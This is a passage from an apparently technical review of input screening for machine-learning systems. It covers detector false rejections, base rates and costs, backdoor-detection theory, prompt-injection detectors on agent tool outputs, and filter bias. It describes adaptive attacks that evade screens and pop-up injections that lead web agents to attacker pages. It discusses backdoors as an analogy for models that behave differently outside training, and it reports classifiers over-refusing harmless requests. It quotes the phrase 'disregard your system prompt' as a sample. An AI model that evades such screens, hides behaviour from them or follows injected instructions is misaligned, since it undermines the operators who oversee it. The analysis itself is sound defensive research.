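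By Tramèr's sum, the whole system has a robust accuracy of about 30% on CIFAR-10 (after 5.6% false rejections, 57.2% missed attacks and 7.0% ordinary errors), so it does not imply a surprisingly robust classifier at 4/255. The best hardened classifier, with no screen, has more than twice that robust accuracy at the same limit. The comparison is a little unfair, because the verifier is a small network that an operator could add to an existing system. Still, the verifier got its results by learning to label attacked images correctly, which is the same task as hardening a classifier, as one would expect from Tramèr's argument.

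According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no current defence combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for models handling both text and images. Hardening a model by training it on attacks has survived adaptive tests, but it scales poorly to large models and protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

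### Screens that only make attacks more expensive

A screen that an expert can defeat may still be worth having, because many attackers are not experts. Vassilev and colleagues describe phishing pages whose makers cropped and blurred the images, but nothing suggests that they had studied the detector. For an operator facing attackers like these, a screen's performance against fixed attacks is a reasonable guide until better attack tools go on sale.

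Screens can also hinder an attacker who knows about them. In the 2017 re-test, one detector forced the attacker to make changes to CIFAR-10 images five times larger, though they were still invisible. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that tracking similar queries limits how many an attacker can send. Lee and colleagues tested their own screen, which works this way, against an adaptive attack called OARS, which fooled the model only by adding a great deal of noise to the images. They argue from the screen's design that any other attempt to evade it would need similarly large changes, but they did not test this with further attacks.

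Estimates of how much effort it takes to evade a screen can become outdated as soon as a new attack appears. In tests reported in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight, an older screen that looks for similar queries, detected between 95% and 100% of runs of the leading attacks but none of the runs of the paper's new attack.

How much a screen hinders an attacker depends heavily on what the operator does after flagging an input. Suppose the screen catches 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once, since $1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88$. If the operator instead closes an account at the first flag, the attacker has a 10% chance per account and needs about ten accounts on average. That is a serious obstacle if opening an account requires a passport, but a small one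 if it requires only an email address. An attacker who has a copy of the screen avoids both the repeated attempts and the extra accounts by testing inputs privately. Closing accounts also affects honest users: at a false-rejection rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 legitimate inputs has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends combining signals that work in unrelated ways, such as a text's source and its content, because an attacker then has to evade all of them at once. This is harder than evading one, though not necessarily much harder. Combining signals helped in the results for USAD. It also increases false rejections, since two unrelated screens that each reject 1% of legitimate inputs will together reject about 2%.

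### Whether anyone can detect a backdoor trigger at run time

Backdoors raise a different problem, because the model itself has changed. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers can weaken three well-known screens for triggered inputs, called STRIP, SCAn and TeCo, by narrowing the gap between the scores of triggered and ordinary inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when such detection is possible in principle. They define it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

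1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some permitted class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

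Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much of the function's behaviour the attacker changes, not the distance between images. The trigger comes from the same distribution as the legitimate inputs, so no anomaly score computed from the input alone could do better than guessing. The defender has to examine how the function handles the input.

With unlimited computation, the answer depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, written $d$, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, and that no method can guarantee doing much better than guessing if $\varepsilon$ is well above $1/d$.

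The defender wins by relearning the function. It draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer on the input being screened. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the sample probably contains none of the inputs whose answers the attacker changed, so the prediction follows the original function. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. With enough repetitions, the chance of failure is provably below about $15 d \varepsilon$. For $d = 100$ and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, that is 0.15%. If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

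This exact method takes exponential time, so its running time multiplies each time the problem grows by a fixed amount. If the class can be learned quickly, it can also be defended quickly. But Christiano and colleagues also show, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast method can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits. An attacker can scramble such a circuit so thoroughly that the defender cannot find the one answer that has changed. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although a trained network may be hard to decipher in a looser sense.

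For decision trees, detection can be much easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender counts the tests and rejects the input if there were too many. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and legitimate inputs are random strings of bits. A leaf that is 20 or more tests deep receives at most about one of these inputs in a million. Since there are at most 1,000 such leaves, rejecting every input that takes 20 or more tests would reject at most about 0.1% of legitimate inputs.

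It also catches nearly every backdoor that changes fewer than about one answer in a trillion ($2^{-40}$). If both trees reached their answer for the trigger in fewer than 20 questions, fewer than 40 bits of the input would determine both answers. The trees would then disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is more than $2^{-40}$ of all inputs. So at least one of the two paths must be at least 20 questions long, and for a random trigger it is very likely the one in the backdoored tree.

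These results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could start with a function that already behaves oddly on that input and give the defender a version with the oddity moved elsewhere, and the defender could not tell which was the original. Real attackers do choose their triggers, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, so in this respect the game makes defense too easy. But it also makes defense too hard by letting the attacker rewrite the function in any way, while someone who can only poison training data has much less control.

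Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate during training and behave differently elsewhere. Nobody picks a trigger at random in that case either, and relearning the function may reproduce the behaviour, since it arose from learning. They are more hopeful about methods that examine how the model reaches its answer, such as the question count for decision trees, but they note that few examples exist. A developer could also inspect the complete training process, which the defender in the game cannot do.

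## How often legitimate inputs are rejected, and what it costs

A screen with a low false-rejection rate can still reject far more legitimate inputs than hostile ones, because most services receive few attacks. The *base rate* is the share of all incoming inputs that are hostile. Write $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $r$ for the false-rejection rate. A share $bd$ of all inputs is then hostile and flagged, and a share $(1-b)r$ is legitimate and flagged, so

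$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)r}$$

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is hostile, and a screen detects 95% of hostile inputs and wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate ones. In a million inputs, the screen flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged inputs, or 0.94%, are hostile.

Even if the screen caught all 100 attacks, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks would rise only to 0.99%. Cutting the false-rejection rate to 0.01% would raise that share to nearly half, because the screen would flag only about 100 legitimate inputs along with the 95 attacks it catches.

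When people hear that a test is 99% accurate, they tend to overlook how rare the thing it detects is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how base rates affect software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software detected every hostile record and raised a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it detected only 70% of hostile records, about 42% of its alarms would be false.

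Axelsson chose these numbers as reasonable guesses because real figures for attempted intrusions were hard to get. Operators of machine-learning systems have much the same problem, since they can't count the attacks that nobody noticed. The base rate can also change quickly. If an attacker starts sending a tenth of all the inputs in the first example, 91% of the flagged inputs will be hostile, even though the screen hasn't changed. The operator might notice the attack from the share of inputs flagged, which would jump from 1% to about 10%.

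### When rejecting an input is worth the cost

Even if most flagged inputs are legitimate, rejecting them all may be the right decision. It depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular input is hostile, $C_r$ the cost of wrongly rejecting a legitimate input, and $C_m$ the cost of missing an attack. Rejecting the input costs $(1-p)C_r$ on average, because the rejection is a mistake only if the input is legitimate. Accepting it costs $pC_m$ on average. The operator should therefore reject it when

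$$(1-p)\,C_r < p\,C_m$$

Adding $pC_r$ to both sides and dividing by $C_r + C_m$ gives

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_m}$$

If missing an attack and rejecting a legitimate input do equal harm, the operator should reject any input that is more likely than not to be hostile. If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the operator should reject any input with more than a 1% chance of being hostile.

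Two invented services use the screen from the first example: a museum chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, and a medical practice's assistant that reads incoming email and can pay invoices. For either service, a wrong rejection costs £2 because the person has to telephone instead. A successful attack costs the museum £20 in staff time dealing with an embarrassing answer, but it costs the practice £10,000 in a fraudulent payment.

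| | Museum chatbot | Practice's email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reject when the probability of attack exceeds | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| Cost of 9,999 wrong rejections | £19,998 | £19,998 |
| Saving from 95 attacks stopped | £1,900 | £950,000 |

On average, a flagged input has a 0.94% probability of being hostile, so the practice should reject flagged inputs and the museum should not. The museum could still use the screen with a higher threshold, because inputs with extreme scores are more likely to be hostile than those just above the current threshold.

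To find the right threshold, the operator has to turn a score into a probability. Let $L(s)$ be the number of times more common a score $s$ is among attacks than among legitimate inputs. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times L(s)$$

and combining this with the cost rule gives

$$L(s) > \frac{C_r}{C_m} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the museum should reject only scores that are at least 1,000 times as common among attacks as among legitimate inputs. The practice can reject scores that are only twice as common among attacks. Estimating $L(s)$ requires examples of attacks, and an adaptive attacker will try to produce scores that are common among legitimate inputs.

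### What the cost of a wrong rejection includes

The £2 in these examples covers only the simplest loss of service. Some people will give up instead of calling, and a business may lose a customer over a single rejected payment.

Flagged inputs can be sent to a reviewer instead of being rejected, but this adds delay and labour. At three minutes per email, the practice's staff would need about 505 hours to review the 10,094 flagged emails, and would find one attack about every five hours. At £30 an hour, each review costs £1.50, which is less than the £2 cost of a wrong rejection. Review would save the practice money if the staff judged every email correctly, but people who see more than 100 harmless emails for every attack may stop reading carefully.

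Axelsson expected operators to lose trust in this way. He found no experiments on intrusion alarms, but studies of people running power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. When he grouped his site's million records into 100,000 events, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produced about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. He thought operators would ignore such an alarm, so its detection rate would matter little. He also cited old advice to burglars to act during a building's normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

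*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper instead proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals.

A wrong rejection can also endanger someone. Suppose one of the practice's 9,999 wrongly rejected emails comes from a patient describing the early signs of a stroke, and the practice values the harm from the delay at £1 million. The average cost of a wrong rejection then rises from £2 to about £102, even though the other 9,998 cost no more than before. This raises the cost rule's limit from 0.02% to about 1.01%, just above the 0.94% probability that a flagged email is hostile, so the practice should no longer reject flagged emails automatically.

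An operator who estimates $C_r$ from ordinary complaints would miss this, because emergencies are rare and the people affected may be unable to complain. The practice could reduce the risk by letting staff read every flagged email immediately while preventing the assistant from acting on it. The patient's message would still reach a person, and the fraudulent invoice would remain unpaid.

### Setting a threshold by rank

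The cost rule needs estimates of the base rate and of how attacks score, and many operators have neither. They can still limit the false-rejection rate by comparing each new score with scores from legitimate inputs. For $n$ legitimate reference scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a new score $s$, the *conformal p-value* is

$$p_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

where $\#$ means the number of reference scores that are at least as high as the new one. The screen flags the input if this value is no more than the chosen limit.

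With $n = 999$ and a limit of 1%, the screen flags an input when no more than nine reference scores are at least as high as its own. If a new legitimate input comes from the same source as the 999 reference inputs, it is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places when they are all ranked by score. Its chance of landing in the top ten, and so being flagged, is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%. Tied scores can only lower this chance. The result holds even if the scores don't follow a normal distribution and the model behind them is inaccurate.

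The number of reference inputs limits how low an operator can set the false-rejection rate and still flag anything. With 999 reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999. With only 50, a screen set to 1% could never flag an input.

The 1% is also an average over all the samples of 999 reference inputs that the operator might have collected. With any one sample, the actual rate is usually between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and it stays the same until the operator collects new reference data. With 99,999 reference inputs, the range narrows to about 0.94% to 1.06%.

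The guarantee fails when new legitimate inputs differ from the reference inputs. In tests of the sparse-autoencoder detector, for example, a threshold meant to flag 2% of legitimate images flagged 22 of 100 when the inputs changed from medical images to photographs. The guarantee can also fail if the operator built the score from the same 999 reference inputs, because a fitted model often rates its own training examples as more normal than new ones, so the operator should use separate inputs to build the score.

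Attacks among the reference inputs cause the opposite problem. If the ten highest reference scores come from undetected attacks, the screen will flag a new input only if it scores higher than at least one of them. It will flag few legitimate inputs, but it will also miss many new attacks.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the overall rate of false rejections, so they may fall mostly on one group of users. It also gives no information about the detection rate. A p-value of 0.002 means that about 2 in 1,000 legitimate inputs would score at least as high. It is not the probability that the input is harmless, and when adversarial inputs are rare, an input with that score is still probably legitimate.

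### Fifteen detectors on the outputs of tools

A threshold also has to suit the user's whole task, which may involve several inputs. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, such as an email search or a payment system, and reading what they return. Because an attacker may have written part of what a tool returns, developers often screen every tool output for prompt injection, and a single false alarm can stop the whole task.

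Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often fifteen prompt-injection detectors released between 2023 and 2026 reject legitimate inputs. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents in areas such as banking and travel. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attack, and collected 339 outputs from 97 tasks. The same method yielded another 1,533 outputs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

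ProtectAI v2, a detector from 2024, flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold. Counting a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its outputs, Liu found that it would have stopped 69.1% of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 78%. The tasks had about 3.5 outputs each. If every output had an independent 30.1% chance of a false alarm, the share of tasks stopped would be

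$$1 - (1 - 0.301)^{3.5} \approx 71\%$$

This is close to the measured figure, but the formula is less accurate for some detectors. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of outputs, which would stop about 74% of tasks if the flags were independent. It stopped only 53.6% because its false alarms were more concentrated in the same tasks, so an operator has to measure stopped tasks directly. As a rough guide, keeping stopped tasks to 1% would require a false-rejection rate of about 0.3% per output for tasks of this length, and about 0.02% for tasks with 50 outputs.

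The table shows six of the detectors. "Ordinary text" means passages from web pages, business emails and README files (the introductory pages of software projects). The last column gives the share of AgentDojo attacks each detector catches at a 1% false-rejection rate. The other columns use the default thresholds.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught |
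|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% |

A detector's false rejection rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a developer who tested it on those would have expected few false rejections on tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of ordinary text but hardly any tool outputs.

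Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training examples. Tool outputs often look nothing like prose and may be lists of records with field names and punctuation, or bare confirmations. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to an AgentDojo output that only confirmed a password update.

Liu's experiments with formatting support this. Removing HTML and other markup from README files reduced PIGuard's false-rejection rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's from 9.8% to 4.2%. In a set of AgentDojo outputs that included attacks, removing the field names cut PIGuard's false-rejection rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed at about 74%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the text's source. When Liu labelled the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-rejection rate on them fell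 from 85.6% to 4.4%.

Even with the field names removed, however, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo attacks at a false-rejection rate of 1%. Training on the wording of an attack did not help it much either. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as parts of tool outputs. At the same false-rejection rate, it caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine.

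The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and it caught the most attacks on both sets of tasks. But training on such data can't be the only way to avoid false alarms, because Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost nothing and its description mentions no such data. Liu could examine the training data of only two detectors, so his explanation is plausible but untested for the others.

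The detectors ranked similarly by false alarm rate on the two sets of tool outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For detection rate, the correlation was only 0.28. Results from someone else's agent are therefore a better guide to a detector's false alarms than to its detection rate, but even the false alarms need checking, since Prismor's rate jumped from 6.5% to 46.2%. Real tool outputs are messier than simulated ones. The detection rates are probably also too high because Liu set and tested each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs and used only fixed attacks.

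### Harmless questions about attacks

Ordinary test data may also contain few prompts about security. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless prompts from public sets of instructions and conversations. The prompts covered subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. They tested seven detectors, including three they trained themselves.

Their best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of these. Its $F_1$ score on the standard test was 0.988, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are hostile. But 53% of the inputs in the test were attacks. Shire and Kim calculated that the detector's precision would be 89.3% if one input in ten were hostile, and 7.0% if one in 1,000 were.

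The 31.4% comes from a deliberately difficult set of prompts, so it doesn't estimate the false-rejection rate of a typical service. If 1% of a service's legitimate prompts resembled these and the rest were ordinary, the overall rate would be about 1.5%. At a security company where half of the legitimate prompts resembled these, it would be about 16%.

Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, because many of the harmless prompts had very high scores. In one training run, 32.1% of a larger set, which also included 600 prompts written to resemble attacks, scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range, but none of their three detectors could keep $F_1$ at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the 872 prompts. With $F_1$ at that level, the lowest rate for the best detector was 22.6% on average. Rescaling the scores to give more accurate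 probabilities didn't help either, because it didn't change their order.

Vocabulary may be part of the cause. Shire and Kim's simplest detector, which weighs words and pairs of words, had learnt to associate terms such as "disregard", "hidden" and "system" with attacks. It gave a 71.7% probability of attack to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. A list of forbidden patterns did worse, catching only 3.5% of the attacks in the standard test while flagging 22.9% of the larger set of harmless prompts.

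The researchers then added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. For the best detector, false rejections fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. The new training examples were also specially written, so the detector may have learnt to recognise that style of prompt. A developer who tested only on prompts of the same style would have missed the false rejections that remained on the public ones.

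Shire and Kim also tested ProtectAI v2. Across their tests and Liu's, the detector at its default threshold flagged 0.5% of web pages, 1.2% of emails, 9.8% of README files, 21.6% of harmless prompts about security or resembling attacks, 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. A false-rejection rate for this detector is therefore incomplete without a description of the legitimate inputs it was measured on.

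### Retraining a detector on the attacks it missed

Developers often respond to missed attacks by adding them to the training data, which can greatly increase false alarms. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, studied agents that use websites on a person's behalf. Their pop-up attacks imitated ordinary requests to sign in, allow notifications or prove that the visitor is human. The buttons in the pop-ups led to a page or file the attacker controlled.

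They retrained the WARD-2B detector on their attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the text in those pages' pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the harmful links. One agent saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

| | Attacks that succeeded, before → after | Harmless pop-ups flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using screenshots only | 91.5% → 0% | 1.1% → 38.9% |
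| Agent that also received page elements | 87.0% → 0% | 1.1% → 76.7% |

The retrained detector also flagged 45.6% and 42.1% of harmless pop-ups from an older collection, where the original had flagged none. It may have learnt to treat the look of a pop-up as a sign of attack. The attack pages all used pop-ups, so this would have easily separated them from harmless pages during training.

The 0% was measured on the fixed pages used to train the detector, so it may not hold against an attacker who knows about the retrained version and tries others. Even if it held for every attack, retraining might do more harm than good. For the agent using screenshots, retraining prevents 91.5 compromises for every 100 hostile pop-ups but adds 37.8 false alarms for every 100 harmless ones. If 1 pop-up in 10,000 is hostile, a compromise would have to do more than about 4,100 times as much harm as a wrongly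 stopped task for retraining to be worthwhile. For the other agent, the figure is about 8,700 times.

The measured false alarm rate depended heavily on which harmless pages were tested. In another test, Zhang and colleagues ran the original detectors on ten websites, with and without an ordinary cookie banner, and none raised an alarm in 60 runs. However, those runs covered only 20 different pages. If the pages are independent, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%.

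### Refusal rates on real traffic

Most published false-rejection rates come from test collections, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published some from its own users' traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers (2025)* describes the first version, which used one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check the model's replies.

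Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a newer version in shadow mode, where it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% reported for the first version.

The first stage of the newer system monitors every conversation using a calculation on the model's internal features that takes little compute. It sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together. The final score combines the results of both stages, and the system refuses fewer than 1% of the queries sent to the classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. However, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the whole system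 can't detect a larger share of attacks than the first stage does.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any real attacks. The false-rejection rate can't be much above 0.05% under either definition, but the difference matters more when judging what share of refusals are mistakes. Under the second definition, if 1 query in 10,000 were hostile, at least 400 of the 500 refusals in a million queries would be mistakes, because only 100 of the queries would be hostile.

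Anthropic's summary also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of that drop came before the latest changes. Their results for four systems show what the changes achieved. The attack figures come from people paid to break each system, and include only attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

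| System | Production queries refused | Serious attacks found per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 1.9 | 100 |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 0.036% | 0.9 | 28 |
| Two stages, starting with internal features | 0.050% | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The final system refused more queries than the two before it. Its main advantage was that it used much less computation, and it may also have been more secure. The evidence on security is limited because testers found only one serious attack on the final system in about 198,000 attempts, and two to thirteen on each of the others. The questions and payments also differed between some of the tests.

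For the first three systems, the researchers had set a threshold so that the classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. The difference favoured users this time, but the rate measured on WildChat did not carry over exactly to production traffic, even though both consisted of ordinary chatbot use.

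The refusal rate can also be low overall but high on the subjects the screen covers. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on those, a system that refused 0.05% of queries overall would refuse 5% of them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the first version of its system did not produce a statistically significant increase in refusals on user traffic. An increase of 0.38 percentage points would add only about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be hard to distinguish from chance, but it could still affect thousands of people on a large service.

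Anthropic later accepted many more false rejections for a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This is consistent with the cost rule. If a more capable model could do more damage, $C_m$ is higher, so the company should refuse at a lower probability of attack.

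The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the company as saying that these safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain several queries. If sessions had ten queries each and the flags were independent, flagging 0.5% of queries would affect about 5% of sessions. The 5% also includes any sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger.

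When Fable 5's biology safeguards flag a query, the system can switch to a less capable model instead of refusing to answer. The user still gets a reply, which lowers $C_r$ and justifies flagging more queries than if the system refused outright. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The company expected the largest benefit for everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means. Judging the update by the cost rule also requires knowing how many more attacks the revised safeguards let through.

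## Which legitimate inputs are rejected, and ways to keep them

A false-rejection rate is an average over all legitimate inputs, and it can hide large differences between the people who send them. Suppose 95% of a service's legitimate inputs come from one group of users and 5% from another, and a screen rejects 0.5% of the larger group's inputs and 10.5% of the smaller group's. The overall rate is

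$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 10.5\% = 1.0\%$$

An operator who checks only the overall rejection rate will conclude that the screen meets its 1% target, although members of the smaller group are 21 times as likely to have a legitimate input rejected.

### Why rare groups score as anomalous

Screening can reject legitimate inputs from a smaller group more often without anyone intending it. Many anomaly scores measure distance from the centre of the reference data, and the largest group mostly determines where that centre is. Suppose a measurement averages 0 for a group that makes up 95% of the data and 4 for a group that makes up the other 5%. The overall average is 0.2, so a typical input from the larger group is 0.2 away from it and one from the smaller group is 3.8 away. If the groups were the same size, the average would be 2 and both would be equally far from it.

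Measuring the distance to the nearest reference inputs has a similar effect. If two groups cover equal areas when plotted on two measurements, and one has 1/19 as many examples, its neighbours will be about $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times as far apart.

A modest difference between the groups can produce the rates of 0.5% and 10.5%. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the smaller group's average needs to be only 1.3 standard deviations higher.

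Trained detectors can acquire the same fault from their labelled examples. Much of the evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, which are trained to detect abusive language rather than the attacks most input screens target, but which also flag text that scores above a threshold. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, explains that words for a group of people can become false signs of toxicity if they appear too often in the abusive training examples. It also cites a 2019 study in which models trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. People who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels.

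A higher threshold reduces false rejections for every group but may leave a gap between groups. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots one toxicity model's false-rejection rate against its threshold. The rate was higher for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes.

### Filters on web text

Filtering the web pages used to train language models can remove some groups' writing more than others'. The makers of C4, a large collection of English web text, discarded every document containing a word from a list of "bad" words. This is conventional validation, since the list is a written rule. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. They used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, to assign each document its most likely variety of English.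 The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

These figures, together with the make-up of the finished collection, imply that the list removed about 6.3% of documents overall. Documents in African American English made up about 0.1% of the collection before this step, so removing 42% of them hardly changed the overall rate. The rates for the smaller groups are uncertain because a model trained on tweets may misclassify the dialect of longer documents.

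Many of the documents the list removed were harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and the clusters that were largely sexual held only 31% of the documents. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

Statistical filters also remove some kinds of writing much more often than others. A quality filter gives high scores to pages that resemble a chosen collection, such as Wikipedia. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on websites whose creators describe themselves on an "About" page. One filter, set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors. It gave higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and home inspectors presumably write little text like that.

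Another filter, CLD2, is meant to keep pages in English, but it was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained two languages, but language filters also misjudged English text containing foreign names and places. Topic explains part of the difference, since 29% of the East Asian websites fell into one low-scoring category about equipment. Even after the researchers controlled for topic and length, language filters gave Asian pages the lowest scores.

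The researchers expected filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors, but nearly all the filters preferred pages by individuals. The researchers also unexpectedly found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output. However, in an earlier audit summarised in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), GPT-3's quality filter favoured text from wealthier, larger and more urban schools.

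Filters differ in which group they remove more text about. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web text that mentions named people. They grouped the people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin, with African Americans counted as post-colonial. The table gives the share of sentences that each of four filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
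|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to selected web pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The profanity classifier removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. But the last filter removed far more text, and it removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women. Used alone, it would raise women's share of the mentions from roughly 21% to 25%. An audit therefore has to test all of a developer's filters together.

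### Whether identity or wording causes the rejection

Language-model developers also use guardrails, models that check text while a system is running. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guardrails and four training-data filters on sentences from the web. One guardrail, Llama Guard, flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Another, Qwen3Guard, flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. These rates are high partly because every sentence in the comparison had already been flagged by at least one filter, so they are a poor guide to rates for ordinary text.

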